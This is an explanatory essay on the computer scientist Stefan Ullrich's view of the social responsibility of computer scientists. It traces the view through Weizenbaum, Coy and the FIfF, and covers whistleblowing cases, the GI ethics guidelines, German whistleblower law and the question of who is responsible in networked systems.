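# Stefan Ullrich on the social responsibility of computer scientists

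## Where the argument comes from: Weizenbaum, Coy and the FIfF

Stefan Ullrich is a German computer scientist and philosopher who argues that the people who build computing systems share responsibility for what those systems do to society, because they decide questions of value when they make technical decisions. He belongs to critical informatics, a German-speaking tradition whose members examine the social and political effects of their own field, computer science (*Informatik* in German). He has done much of his writing on the subject with colleagues.

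According to his online curriculum vitae, *Dr. Stefan Ullrich*, Ullrich studied at Humboldt University in Berlin from 2000 to 2009, with philosophy as his minor. He then worked until 2013 in the university's group "Informatics in Education and Society" under Wolfgang Coy, who supervised his doctorate on the technical foundations of public reasoning. From 2011 to 2019 he was spokesperson of the ethics group of the German Informatics Society (GI), the field's professional body, and later its deputy spokesperson. He led a group on responsibility and the internet of things at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute on the networked society, until September 2022.

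According to an undated Weizenbaum Institute staff profile, *Dr. Stefan Ullrich*, he has filled the chair of media aesthetics and media technology at Leuphana University in Lüneburg on an interim basis since 2023, while his job at a government-funded workshop on AI for environmental protection is on hold. He is not on the team list in *Out Now* (2026), a news page of the Leuphana institute that houses the chair, so the arrangement may have ended.

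### ELIZA and the powers people see in machines

Joseph Weizenbaum, after whom the Berlin institute is named, fled Nazi Germany with his Jewish family in 1936, at thirteen, and made his career as a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). There, between 1964 and 1966, he wrote ELIZA, a program that carried on typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who repeats patients' statements back to them as questions. The program searched each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a pattern stored with that keyword, and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. A user who mentioned his mother might be asked to say more about his family. If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "please go on".

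The machine can follow this procedure without knowing what a mother is. A therapist can keep a conversation going without showing any knowledge of the world. In *100 Jahre Joseph Weizenbaum* (2022), an issue of FIfF-Kommunikation for Weizenbaum's centenary, Coy remarks that the software's limits made the therapeutic setting necessary.

People took the program far more seriously than Weizenbaum had intended. The psychologist Kenneth Colby, with whom he had worked at Stanford, hoped that computers would largely carry out therapy, or at least support it. Weizenbaum could not believe that anyone would help people in distress by systematically lying to them, since the program printed "I understand" when there was no "I" that understood. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled his shock that a short exchange with the program, which he regarded as a caricature of a conversation,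 could set off "powerful delusional thinking". He wrote that the reactions had taught him how wildly even an educated public can exaggerate the powers of a technology it does not understand, and that it may even want to.

Weizenbaum then argued that the limits on the use of computers are ethical and don't depend on whether a computer can perform a task. As nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The information ethicist Rafael Capurro, who quotes the passage in FIfF-Kommunikation, also reports that the book was badly received at Stanford. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, challenged Weizenbaum to show him a way to knowledge besides science. Weizenbaum replied by asking whether an authentic model of man could do without philosophical and moral thinking. As Weizenbaum noticed, the two were answering different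 questions. McCarthy wanted to know how one finds out what is true, and Weizenbaum wanted to know who decides what a machine is for. The ELIZA episode bears on the responsibility of programmers because anyone who thinks that the machine itself understands and judges has little reason to ask Weizenbaum's question.

### The founding of the FIfF

Weizenbaum found an audience in Germany before he had an organisation there. Thomas Barthel, who had already worked as a commercial programmer, heard him lecture in 1971 at the opening of the informatics department in Hamburg. Weizenbaum said that a complex program could not be finished without errors. Barthel had always blamed the errors in his own programs on his inadequacy, and now someone from the university was telling him that they lay in the technology. About eight years later, Barthel helped organise a conference on computers and progress. The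 speakers included typesetters who had lost their trade to the computer and car workers who were resisting surveillance of their performance. By Barthel's account, the president of the GI later told the organisers that informatics was not the place for any further dealings with such people.

Concern about unreliable software also led to the founding of the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility (FIfF) in Bonn in 1984. Two of its members, Hans-Jörg Kreowski and Aaron Lye, describe the motive in issue 4/2021 of its journal, *FIfF-Kommunikation* (FIfF, 2021). Automatic early-warning systems for nuclear attack were about to come into use in Europe. Warning times were so short that there would be little chance to check an alarm, and large software systems were notoriously faulty, so many specialists feared an accidental nuclear war. Computer scientists could see this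 danger better than most people, and their own profession was helping to produce it.

Weizenbaum co-founded the FIfF with Christiane Floyd, the first woman to hold a chair of computer science in Germany, who became the association's first head. Barthel remembers being told by telephone that a German offshoot of the American group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility was about to start and that he had to come to Bonn. He writes that Weizenbaum wanted no official position in it, only a mouthpiece for critical informatics. According to a biographical note in the FIfF's *Laudatio anlässlich der Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2018 an Wolfgang Coy* (2018), Weizenbaum also brought Pentagon strategy papers that were hard to get in Germany. These accounts come from friends and fellow members, who may flatter him a little, but they agree that he recruited people and lent the new group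 his name and knowledge.

Christine Fischer, a FIfF board member from 1987 to 1991, writes in FIfF-Kommunikation that members who worked with computers all day and wrote speeches against them in the evening felt half schizophrenic and kept apologising for it in public. Weizenbaum answered that he criticised society and the computer's role in it, not computers themselves, since criticising a computer is pointless.

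### "Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter"

In July 1986 Weizenbaum put his case to the profession at a GI conference in Karlsruhe on work and information technology. The monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* published the talk that September under the title "Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter" ("Without us it can't go on").

He began with the weapons that threatened everyone on earth. Nobody could have developed them, he said, without the serious and even enthusiastic help of computer specialists. He concluded that these specialists share the guilt for the state of the world and have the power to change it. Someone who carries a poster at a peace demonstration can be dodging this responsibility if he never asks whether his daily work helps make the weapons possible.

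Weizenbaum blamed language for much of researchers' blindness to what their work is for. A doctoral student had described his planned thesis to him as a scene in which a child tells an animated kitten on a screen to give a ball to its friend the bear, and the kitten obeys. Weizenbaum translated this into a scene in which a fighter pilot's assistant system reports a column of enemy tanks, the pilot tells it to destroy such things without bothering him, and it fires the missiles. The pilot's assistant was one of three actual weapons projects in the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme for which the American military had set aside, by his figure, about 600 million dollars. The psychological distance between the kitten and a young man burning in a tank is enormous, and it allows a researcher at first not to know what his work is for, and in the end not to ask.

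The usual defence is that a computer is a neutral tool and that a technician cannot know in advance what others will do with it. Weizenbaum heard this from scientists at the Draper Laboratory, in the building next to his office, who pointed out that the same guidance work had taken men to the moon and would make sure that missiles aimed at Moscow hit Moscow. He replied that the military takes up every scientific result it can use, as it did with flight, nuclear fission and the computer. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever claims that a given development has no military use, and specialists have to find out how their work will be used rather than plead ignorance.

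Once a computer scientist has found out what purpose his work serves, he has to decide whether he would serve that purpose with his own hands. Weizenbaum asked an imagined colleague, whose machine could simulate better hydrogen bombs, to picture himself in Hiroshima in 1945 and consider whether he would do that to people himself. Weizenbaum was willing to discuss the matter with a colleague who would carry on because he thinks that only such a horror can keep the peace. A colleague who says that he could not do it has to stop the work. Weizenbaum's position was not pacifist. He conceded that a state needs its military as a town needs a fire brigade, but no town wants a brigade that also sets fires in the surrounding villages.

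He expected people to object that somebody else would do the job anyway. He said this excuse could justify any crime, such as robbing a drunk because the next passer-by would do it otherwise. He thought the excuse reflected the most widespread mental illness of the age, the individual's self-fulfilling belief in their own powerlessness. He counted it as a success to wake up a few students, encourage people who already had doubts or get the subject onto the agenda, even if the whole profession did not go on strike, because he thought courage was as infectious as fear.

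The argument is strongest on the duty to ask and weaker on what refusal achieves. "Without us" is true of the profession as a whole but of almost none of its members individually. The story of the drunk shows only that being replaceable does not excuse an act, not that declining the act prevents anything. And if armies absorb every useful result, as the argument assumes, the question about end use has the same answer for a hospital database as for a missile, unless one also considers how close and how likely the military use is. Weizenbaum gives no rule for judging either.

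Ullrich and Andrea Knaut, a computer scientist who had also worked in Coy's group, introduced the essay when the FIfF reprinted it in 2021. They found it more topical than ever after 35 years. They wrote that the military AI Weizenbaum had warned against was by then in use in distributed weapons systems that combine image recognition with autonomous flight and that people operate in comfort from a distance. Following Weizenbaum, they call the promise of perfectly accurate killing without a perpetrator a collective delusion. Their word for "without a perpetrator", *täterlos*, comes closer than anything else in their short text to Ullrich's own theme, since it describes an act for which nobody seems to answer. They present Weizenbaum as someone who warned without being a pessimist and kept appealing to the reason of the people who design things. They do not discuss the gaps in his argument.

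Knaut and Ullrich also edited the centenary issue a year later. Their editorial notes open with a comic dialogue in which ELIZA, the film computer HAL 9000 and Microsoft's short-lived chatbot Tay try to write the editorial for them, until HAL refuses to release it. They then recommend *Computer Power and Human Reason* as compulsory reading for everyone who designs, makes, runs or uses IT systems. They write that it gives a clear account of the theory of computation and a fundamental critique of a society whose values are shifting from human judgement to calculation. Ullrich had by then published a chapter, "Ausrechnen statt entscheiden" ("Calculating instead of deciding"), whose title echoes Weizenbaum's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*.

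In a separate piece in FIfF-Kommunikation, which he signed alone, Ullrich tells how he met Weizenbaum. At an evening on Alan Turing organised by Coy's chair, Ullrich, then a student of about twenty, got talking over wine to an elderly man with an American accent. Ullrich warned him about surveillance and our fatal dependence on technology, and recommended an ethical guideline for design. After each sentence the man said that this was very interesting and asked to hear more. Ullrich realised only years later that the man was Weizenbaum, playing a live version of ELIZA with him. He gives the meeting as a main reason for the centenary issue, and asks which of the warnings from the 1970s still hold and who has carried them further. He does not say there that he took his idea of responsibility from the 1986 essay, though it is fair to infer from his choice to introduce that essay that he partly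 did.

### Coy and the teaching of judgement

Before his studies, Ullrich thought informatics was a training course for male programmers. At Coy's chair he learned that the field affects society and that value decisions influence the design of technical artefacts. He credits fellow students and colleagues with teaching him this, and names Coy only as the future supervisor whose advice had led him to try the subject.

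Coy came to these questions from the formal side of the field, with a doctorate on the complexity of hardware tests. He taught in Bremen from 1979, where "informatics and society" became a compulsory subject, and at Humboldt University from 1996 to 2013. In *Weder vollständig noch widerspruchsfrei* ("Neither complete nor free of contradiction", first published in 2001), Coy (2018) sets out why every informatics department should teach informatics and society.

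A programmer has to state a task without context, as a strict calculation. That was easy as long as computers did numerical work. The further informatics moves into industry and everyday life, the vaguer the tasks become and the more their setting matters. Banks, for example, have their own rules for rounding, and the controller of an anti-lock brake has to react within a fixed time. Legal, political and above all economic constraints may be stricter than either. But the degree courses, in Coy's account, had considered only two practical limits, computing time and memory, both internal to the machine. Employers were already complaining that graduates communicated badly and had little sense of how people would use their work.

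Coy also wanted the new subject to reflect on informatics as a whole, which no specialised course can do alone, and to train critical judgement. By this he meant the ability to recognise and analyse actual or potential conflicts in a concrete setting and then reach a value judgement. This goes against the habits of a mathematical discipline that has good reason to exclude all contradictions from its calculi. But contradictions are normal in business, politics and research, and a graduate who has only met problems with one best solution is badly prepared for them.

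Some of Coy's colleagues thought a separate subject unnecessary if all the other courses dealt with social questions. Coy found the wish understandable but thought it was wrong to conclude that the subject could be dropped, because the material runs from information law and economics to the history of the field and professional ethics, and nobody can teach all that in passing. His group borrowed a method from the lawyers and had students argue both sides of current controversies in a kind of public hearing. He also suggested that lecturers could present a problem as a story instead of a system. He reports good experiences with the storytelling but offers no evidence that such teaching changes what graduates later do at work. The title is a logician's joke about the limits of formal systems, applied to teaching, which will never be complete if it stays correct and will provoke contradiction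 if it is lively.

Weizenbaum wanted each specialist to decide yes or no about his own job and act on that decision, whereas Coy expected students to judge the same case differently and saw learning to tolerate such disagreement as part of their training. Kreowski, who wrote the FIfF's speech in Coy's honour and was also one of Ullrich's doctoral supervisors, counts Ullrich among the "Coyanerinnen und Coyaner", the members of a Coy school. Ullrich's later work gives the label some support. The casebook he published with seven co-editors in 2023 consists of invented stories that end in questions, which is close to what Coy was recommending in 2001. Its format also draws partly on a 2009 book on ethical problems in informatics that Coy wrote with four colleagues.

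## Whistleblowing and conscience, from 2011

A computer scientist who takes Weizenbaum's advice and stops working on a harmful project still has to decide whether to tell anyone about it. An insider who reports such a project to a responsible office or to the public is a whistleblower. Ullrich took up the subject in 2011 with Debora Weber-Wulff, Christina Class, Wolfgang Coy, Constanze Kurz and David Zellhöfer in a four-page fictional case, "Fallbeispiel: Whistleblower-Plattform" ("Case study: whistleblower platform"). It appeared in Matthias Maring's *Fallstudien zur Ethik in Wissenschaft, Wirtschaft, Technik und Gesellschaft* (2011), alongside studies of the atomic bomb, the Challenger disaster and child slavery in the cocoa trade.

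### The case of "Inform!"

Andreas runs Inform!, a website for secret documents from anonymous sources. He has set up an anonymous e-mail service and written detailed instructions for sending him material without leaving traces. When a file arrives, he checks it for clues to the sender's identity, does a little research to see whether it is genuine, puts it online and announces it from an anonymous Twitter account. He publishes everything he thinks could be of public interest. The server is in Iceland and nothing connects it with his name. He and a few friends started the site in secret because they believed that the truth had to get out.

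Sabine, a computer scientist, maintains an internet connection that she shares with her neighbour Frank. One Friday she finds a flyer in her letterbox from a group that campaigns against animal rights activists, and she suspects Frank, who dislikes pets. She checks the router's log files and sees which addresses he has visited. The group, No Rights for Food, has a badly secured forum that transmits passwords in plain text in the web address. With some trial and error, Sabine gets the full list of members, including Frank, and everyone's login details. She also learns that the meat industry gives the group a lot of money, and that the group paid for the last summer party of the state's consumer protection ministry.

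That weekend she uploads everything, including the members' names, addresses, telephone numbers and logins. Andreas hesitates. He thinks the lobbying borders on corruption, but the list is full of private details and he fears for the members' families. After a few days he publishes it all. Blogs and newspapers report the story, and the minister distances himself from the group and calls for more openness about lobbying. Activists throw paint at members' houses and deface the forum, where nobody changes the password for days. Some members' children find their full names, photographs and schools on a social network, under the label "brood of animal abusers".

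The authors end with ten unanswered questions. They ask whether morality requires such a platform to exist, and whether Andreas may presume to decide what is of public interest. They also ask whether he must keep to his rule even when it violates people's privacy, since his sources rely on him to publish what they send. About Sabine, they ask whether she may spy on her neighbour, whether she has a duty to act on what she finds, and whether she would have to go to a journalist if Andreas refused. One question concerns the operator of the forum, who could have prevented the affair by storing and sending passwords properly.

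Sabine is hardly a whistleblower in the usual sense, because she neither works for the group nor belongs to it. She read a neighbour's traffic and let herself into a closed forum. Her case is therefore a poor test of whether employees should speak out. It is better suited to examining what a platform does with the material it receives. Andreas treats the upload as a single package, and none of the ten questions asks directly whether he could have published the evidence about the money and held back the list. In his introduction to the volume, Maring gives priority rules for such conflicts. He puts moral rights before preventing harm, and preventing harm before benefit. The rights he means, which he takes from the philosopher Patricia Werhane, include privacy. By these rules, the addresses and passwords should have stayed offline, whatever the publicity achieved. The payments to the ministry's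 party are different, since Maring also puts the common good ahead of particular interests.

### What the GI guidelines require

The case ends with a link to the GI's ethical guidelines, and Ullrich later contributed to their present wording. According to Coy (2018) in *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?*, the GI set up a working group on informatics and responsibility seven years before it adopted its first guidelines in 1994, which it revised in 2004 and 2018. For the 2018 revision, the ethics group worked through 150 contributions from an online discussion. Ullrich and the GI's president then spent a whole evening taking the governing board through the draft.

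In *Gewissensbisse* (2023), the casebook that Ullrich co-edited, Class, Coy and colleagues write that everyone in a pluralist society has to obey the law and that breaking it is an exceptional situation. But they also write that the guidelines clearly make moral judgement the highest standard, and that members must point out wrongs at work even where this conflicts with legal agreements. They call this an unusual challenge and say specialists need training in ethics to meet it.

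The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Unsere ethischen Leitlinien* (2018) is more cautious. Under Article 9, "Zivilcourage" (civil courage), members stand up bravely for human dignity even if laws, contracts or other norms do not expressly require this or stand in the way. The article also applies when a member's duties to a client conflict with responsibility towards other people whom the work affects. In justified exceptional cases, this "can" include drawing public attention to wrongs.

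So the highest standard is human dignity, which is narrower than a member's own moral judgement. Article 3 obliges members to know and observe the law, and Article 4 expects them to recognise the limits of their own judgement. The preamble partly supports the editors, since under it members must raise the matter if the norms of the state, of society or of private bodies contradict the values of the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A member could do that in a meeting. The guidelines permit going public in exceptional cases, but a member who objects internally and then keeps quiet has broken no rule.

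The English version from the German Informatics Society (2018) lacks the sentence about public disclosure. It also shortens Article 6, on organisational structures. In German, members are to work for structures that let people take individual and shared responsibility, but the English article mentions only fair terms of employment. These omissions are probably accidents of translation, but they remove the two passages that matter most to a potential whistleblower.

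The GI also has little power to enforce its guidelines. The preamble commits members to them, but Coy points out that the GI, unlike the American Association for Computing Machinery, cannot require people to sign a commitment to comply when they join. He says the British Computer Society could expel members, and at least in the past expulsion closed off certain jobs, for example in the public sector. In Article 12 of the German text, the GI offers encouragement and says it will try to mediate in conflicts.

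Article 9 would not have helped Sabine much either. A lobby group's money is a matter of public interest, but not easily a question of human dignity, and she had no conflicting duty to a client. The children on the social network have a better claim to the article's protection than she does.

### Snowden and the speaker's risk

Andreas decides alone and in secret what the public may know, and nobody can call him to account. Ullrich (2016) also discusses power without oversight in part of *2016: Kleine Geschichten verborgener Technik* ("2016: Little stories of hidden technology"), a conference talk he gave to the FIfF. He quotes from his doctoral thesis, which he had not yet defended, on the Panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which the staff can see every inmate from the centre.

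Ullrich argues that Bentham, whose Panopticon is usually remembered as a blueprint for total surveillance, was at least as worried about the guards, since prisoners of his day were often at their mercy, and that he wrote far more about checks on the overseers than about the surveillance of prisoners. In an ordinary prison, an inspector has to visit nine hundred cells one after another, which gives the staff time to tidy up the bad ones and tell the inmates what to say. In the Panopticon, he sees everything at once. To keep a check on the inspectors too, Bentham wanted to open the doors to any curious member of the public. He expected this control of power to protect the innocent and punish the guilty.

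Ullrich applies the image to the breaking of secrets. He says Amnesty International uses public letters as a shield. Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor who revealed his government's mass surveillance in 2013, fled into the public sphere of the press while protecting state secrets with public cryptographic keys. Ullrich first thought the title of journalist Glenn Greenwald's book on the affair, *No Place to Hide*, described what the agencies had done to everyone's privacy. After reading the book, he took the title as Greenwald's threat to the secret services of all countries.

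This short passage explains why Ullrich regards publicity as more than a means of informing people. He calls the public a large committee for justice and the specialist public a small committee for checking facts, and sees both as controls on power. Only one sentence is about Snowden himself, and Ullrich does not use the passage to argue that Snowden was right. The Inform! case is a good argument against trusting the large committee too far. Bentham's image works only if the public can tell the innocent from the guilty, and the activists in the story did not distinguish between a lobbyist and his daughter. Andreas had only his rule to rely on, without the journalists who stood between Snowden and the public and could choose what to print.

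In 2022 the FIfF honoured a real operator of such a platform when it created a Weizenbaum prize for peace and social responsibility and gave it to Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. He was then in a British prison and facing extradition to the United States. The editorial in the centenary issue of FIfF-Kommunikation praises his courage and his creative use of technology. In the same issue, Capurro describes Weizenbaum himself as a *parrhesiastes*, someone who speaks a truth that may endanger them.

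Capurro takes the term from the philosopher Michel Foucault's 1983 Berkeley lectures on ancient Greek *parrhesia*, or frank speech. Others have to know whether the speaker is really a truth-teller, the question that occupied the ancients. The speaker also has to know whether what he believes is true, which Foucault regarded as a modern problem. Capurro counts *Computer Power and Human Reason* as frank speech because Weizenbaum challenged the computing profession's picture of reason from within and afterwards called himself a heretic and a dissident.

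The description fits Weizenbaum's manner, but it fits his circumstances less well. He was a professor, he gave away no secrets, and the only danger Capurro documents is the hostile reception at Stanford. The two questions are still useful for judging whistleblowers. A person who risks a career or prison gives others some reason to believe that he means what he says. An anonymous source is safer but doesn't provide that evidence, so the disclosure's credibility depends on whether the documents are genuine. At Inform!, establishing this depends on Andreas and "a little research".

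### Employees who can lose their jobs

Most computer scientists are neither professors nor anonymous, and their employer can dismiss them. A duty of courage may be too much to ask of someone with a mortgage. Matthias Gatzemeier's chapter in Maring's edited volume uses a real case from the pharmaceutical industry to show what can happen in such a situation.

In 1987 the German subsidiary of an international drug company began research on a substance to treat nausea. According to an internal memo, the market would grow significantly if radiation sickness proved treatable, whether from cancer therapy or nuclear war. Two of the company's doctors, one of them also a pharmacist, refused to work on it. They said that as physicians they could not allow their work to be connected with plans for nuclear war. After several discussions the company dismissed them, and they sued.

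The regional labour court in Düsseldorf rejected their claims because it thought an outsider would not find the conflict of conscience convincing. It also worried that if three doctors could refuse at once, others would follow. Gatzemeier asks since when it has mattered in law how many citizens make use of a basic right. In May 1989 the Federal Labour Court overturned the judgment and found that the two claimants had been entitled to refuse. It held that a decision of conscience is any serious moral decision that a person experiences as binding, and that judges may not ask whether it looks reasonable to a third party. They may check only whether the conflict really arises in the work the employee has agreed to do.

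They had still not won their jobs back. The court added that having no other work for such an employee can justify an ordinary dismissal. When the case returned to Düsseldorf, the judges looked only at that point. The company declared that it had no other work for the employees, and the court accepted that it could dismiss them. An employee can therefore lose her job even when the law fully supports her refusal on grounds of conscience.

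Appeals to courage therefore need institutional support, and Ullrich and his co-authors at least hint at this. A footnote to the Inform! case refers to a proposal that the lawyer Dieter Deiseroth submitted to the German parliament in 2008. He wanted to replace the civil code's ban on penalising employees for exercising their rights with a right to report. The new right would have covered people who expose crimes and other breaches of law, criticise abuses inside a firm or object when the firm plays down damage.

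Germany got a general law fifteen years later, when the Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz (Whistleblower Protection Act) came into force on 2 July 2023. It implements an EU directive of 2019. Employers with at least fifty staff have to run an internal reporting office, but workers can go to an external one run by the authorities instead. Employers may not retaliate. If a worker suffers a disadvantage after a report and says that it is a reprisal, the employer has to prove otherwise. Someone who goes to the press is protected only under narrow conditions, for instance if the external office has failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of that Act, with effect from 2 August 2026.

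These rules fit an example that Hannes Federrath (2025) gave new informatics students in Hamburg in his lecture *Zur Verantwortung von Informatiker\*innen*. Engine software in diesel cars detected an emissions test from the steering, air pressure, wheel speeds and running time, and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Somebody had to program this, and a developer who reported it today would be reporting a breach of the law and could do so without putting a name in the newspaper.

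Sabine would get no protection, because she did not get her information through her work and may have committed an offence to obtain it. The two doctors would not be protected either, because research on a drug against nausea is legal, and the Act covers breaches of law and abuses that defeat a law's purpose, not work that an employee finds wrong. The same goes for the missile guidance engineers in the building next to Weizenbaum's office. If they had worked in Germany and refused to go on, they could have relied on the Federal Labour Court's respect for their conscience, but they would also have needed their employer to have other work for them.

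## Who is responsible in complex and networked systems, 2016 to 2023

The two doctors had an internal memo, and the engineers in the building next to Weizenbaum's office knew what their guidance systems would steer. Someone who writes one component of a large networked system often has no such knowledge, and the people it affects may not know it exists. Ullrich discussed this problem in the 2016 talk that also contains his remarks on Snowden, which FIfF-Kommunikation printed in 2017. His stories in *Kleine Geschichten verborgener Technik* range from Galileo's telescope to a Pixar cartoon, and together they form an argument about who is able to check a machine.

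### Hidden machinery

Ullrich announced the talk with Kodak's 1888 slogan, "You press the button, we do the rest". Buyers of such a product don't need to know how it works, and the manufacturer would rather they didn't ask. Ullrich calls the result a technical immaturity that companies are to blame for. This is a play on Kant, who defined enlightenment as people's way out of an immaturity that is their own fault.

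Ullrich's best example is a mechanical duck that the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built in the 1730s. It flapped its wings, stretched its neck for a grain, swallowed it and excreted something that could pass for digested food. Vaucanson wrote that he wanted the whole mechanism to be visible because he meant to demonstrate how it worked, not merely exhibit a machine. He refused to cover it to spare sensitive spectators. But in the end fame mattered more, and the duck went on tour under a perforated skin, with much of its machinery in the pedestal. Its digestion occupied educated Europeans for years. Almost a century later, the magician Jean Eugène Robert-Houdin had to repair the duck and found a bag of droppings hidden behind the stomach.

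Hidden mechanisms prevent control, and nobody could check Vaucanson's claim about the duck's digestion while the bag was out of sight. But the duck also had many visible wheels and levers, which probably made the false part easier to believe. Exposing it took someone with both access and a craftsman's knowledge. Ullrich concludes that transparency does not automatically produce understanding, and he points to the users of ELIZA, who credited the program with intelligence although they had seen its source code.

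Ullrich also argues that hiding a device's workings can be useful. In the Pixar film *Lifted*, a young alien fails an examination because he can't work a console of thousands of identical switches, even though every switch is in plain view. Kodak's button looked like an insult to the customer, but it also allowed everyone to take photographs. Covers on power cables protect small children. Ullrich accepts such hiding only if there are still maintenance hatches that technicians can open and that manufacturers have not glued or soldered shut.

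He doesn't say what this means for his profession, but it follows fairly clearly that if people need training to use an open hatch, everyone else depends on trained people to look inside and report what they find. Computer scientists then have a duty that ordinary users don't, simply because they are among the few who would recognise the bag.

Another of Ullrich's examples is a lake of toxic waste near Baotou in Inner Mongolia, where the world's largest deposits of rare earths lie. The waste comes from the industry that supplies metals for smartphones and tablets. Ullrich read about the lake in a report by the journalist Tim Maughan for the BBC. He uses its coordinates as a heading to show that it is missing from public debate, though any satellite camera can see it. The poisoned water has made fertile land useless for farming, so that land can no longer help to meet the United Nations' goals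 on hunger or health. Ullrich also says that the promoters of networked industry had tackled none of these goals, at least in the poorest regions, but he gives no figures for this sweeping claim. The lake is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a device can work perfectly for its owner while doing damage on another continent, out of sight of both the owner and the programmer.

### Calculating and deciding

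Robert-Houdin could open the mechanical duck and find the trick, but Ullrich asks how people are to judge a program that no longer has a source code in the strict sense, one that states step by step how it reaches its results. Neural networks are roughly like this, because programmers train them on examples instead of writing out the rules. Ullrich was on parental leave at the time and had been watching one-year-olds learn to speak. They say "wau wau" to a photograph of a dachshund, a pencil drawing of a St Bernard and the neighbour's real poodle, even if they have never seen the dog before. He thinks nobody can say how a child does this, yet Google has neural networks write captions for pictures.

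He says the captions are right in 93 per cent of cases, and that in the other seven per cent the system fails completely, with mistakes that are sometimes amusing and sometimes deadly. He then discusses *Accessorize to a Crime*, a face recognition study from Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers printed exaggerated features on spectacle frames. The software either failed to recognise people wearing the frames or mistook them for someone else, in one case the actress Milla Jovovich.

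Ullrich gives no source for the 93 per cent, and image software is much better now than it was in 2016, but the argument doesn't depend on the number. An error rate is an average over many pictures, which is useful to whoever buys the system. If a camera wrongly matches a traveller with a wanted man, the system has failed him entirely, however well it did with everyone else in the station. Somebody has to decide what happens to him, and they can't base that decision on an average.

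Ullrich considers even the word "recognition" misleading, because the system only calculates. Class and colleagues, the eight editors of the 2023 casebook, including Ullrich, object more generally to the common phrase that a computer decides over life and death. They write that a program runs on certain inputs and someone then interprets the result. In their view, calculating is different from deciding, and informatics overlooks the difference far too often. They trace this habit to Leibniz, who hoped that people in a dispute would one day sit down and calculate who was right.

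In the traveller's case, people make decisions at two points. The software turns his face into a list of numbers, compares it with the stored lists and produces a similarity score. Somebody has set the score above which the system reports a match. With a lower threshold, the system catches more wanted people but also bothers more innocent ones, and nobody can calculate how many innocent people it is right to bother for each arrest without first putting a value on both. When the system reports a match, a police officer either accepts it and stops the traveller, or looks again and lets him go. Both the officer and the person who set the threshold can give reasons for what they did and could have acted otherwise. Holding someone responsible means asking for such reasons, and the program has none of its own, so the question has to be put to the people.

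The editors do not develop the argument this way, but it is the best support for their claim. It also has a limit, since an officer may have only three seconds to interpret a result, or orders to stop everyone the system reports. He then interprets the result only in a formal sense. Ullrich saw this danger. In a moral conflict, he says, we no longer have to choose between actions, because we calculate the right one or, better still, have it calculated. He quotes Weizenbaum's late complaint that people used to have to understand a problem thoroughly before they could give it to a computer, but now give it to one because they have not understood it. So Ullrich holds that machines cannot decide and also that people can stop deciding. If they do, others can hold them accountable for it.

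### Double responsibility

The distinction keeps responsibility with people in general but does not specify what a particular programmer owes to whom. In the introduction to the casebook, the eight editors write that everyone who uses, operates, makes or designs IT systems has a double responsibility. These people must realise that their actions have consequences beyond the small circle of people they deal with, possibly far into the future and in the remotest regions of the world. They must also be able to cope with contradictions and with conflicting judgements of what they do. The editors' reason is that, unlike in the mechanical world, a given effect often has no clear cause.

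Baotou fits the part about distant effects very well. The reason for the other part is less convincing, because people can disagree about an action even when everybody knows its causes and effects. The editors give the example of wrapping food individually in plastic, which is good for hygiene and bad for the environment. Nobody disputes either effect, but people still disagree about the wrapping. Uncertainty about causes is a different problem, because it leaves people unsure what they have done. The editors treat the two as one problem, but testing can often reduce a programmer's uncertainty and can't tell her how to weigh hygiene against waste.

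Both duties apply before anything has gone wrong. They require a person to stop and ask what is right, and the editors say that having effects should be reason enough to do so. Neither duty determines who must pay or resign after an accident. Both also apply to users, which fits the idea of a shared task but groups someone who switches on a telephone with the person who designed it. The designer has more responsibility than the user by the logic of Ullrich's maintenance hatch.

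Between the talk and the casebook, the research group that Ullrich led in Berlin studied who is responsible in complex and networked systems. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Responsibility and the Internet of Things*, the group started in 2017, with the computer scientist Bettina Berendt as principal investigator. The internet of things consists of everyday objects with sensors and a network connection, such as a heating thermostat that sends its readings to a company's server. If the flat stays cold, the fault may be in the sensor, the server, the app or the tenant's router, and each has a different owner.

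The group studied the moral and legal sides of responsibility and what was technically feasible. It examined what catchwords from "Industry 4.0" to "smart citizenship" implied about responsibility, liability and regulation. It also asked who had coined the term "internet of things" and in what context, how the media reported on it, and who was heard in the debate. Its members considered the name misleading because they saw the subject as a huge market with data as its new currency. They designed a "Topoi Catalogue", a finding aid for data, literature and recurring patterns of thought, and worked on a tool that used the United Nations' development goals to find scenarios for data platforms and recommendations for politicians. This work mapped the field, but the institute's account of it does not cover who should be held responsible for the cold flat.

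Ullrich's *Diktatorin Verantwortung* ("Responsibility, the dictator") is a three-page paper for the GI's annual conference in Kassel in September 2019. It was part of a session on practical ways to build ethical, legal and social questions into technology projects.

### When many people contribute

A sceptic may accept all this and still object that if five hundred people built a system and none of them caused the harm alone, perhaps nobody is responsible enough to blame. In a 1999 dissertation at Tübingen, Johannes Busse had already called the diffusion of responsibility the core problem of computer ethics.

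The psychologists Hans-Werner Bierhoff and Elke Rohmann explain the phenomenon in the collection by Maring that also contains the Inform! case. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané put people in separate cabins to talk about personal problems over an intercom. One speaker then staged an epileptic seizure, which began with a stammer and became unmistakable after about a minute. Of the participants who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went to help. The figure fell to 62 per cent among those who believed there was one other listener, and to 31 per cent among those who believed there were four others. Later studies with more than 6,000 people in all confirmed the pattern with few exceptions.

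In a 1975 library experiment, a stranger took a watch or twenty dollars from the place of a reader who had stepped away briefly. Three quarters of the participants stepped in when the reader had asked them to keep an eye on things and nobody else sat nearby, but none did when there had been no request and another reader sat there doing nothing. Bierhoff and Rohmann think people can also learn to resist the effect, for example through exercises at school, because it weakens once they know about it. They consider this likely but report no trial of it.

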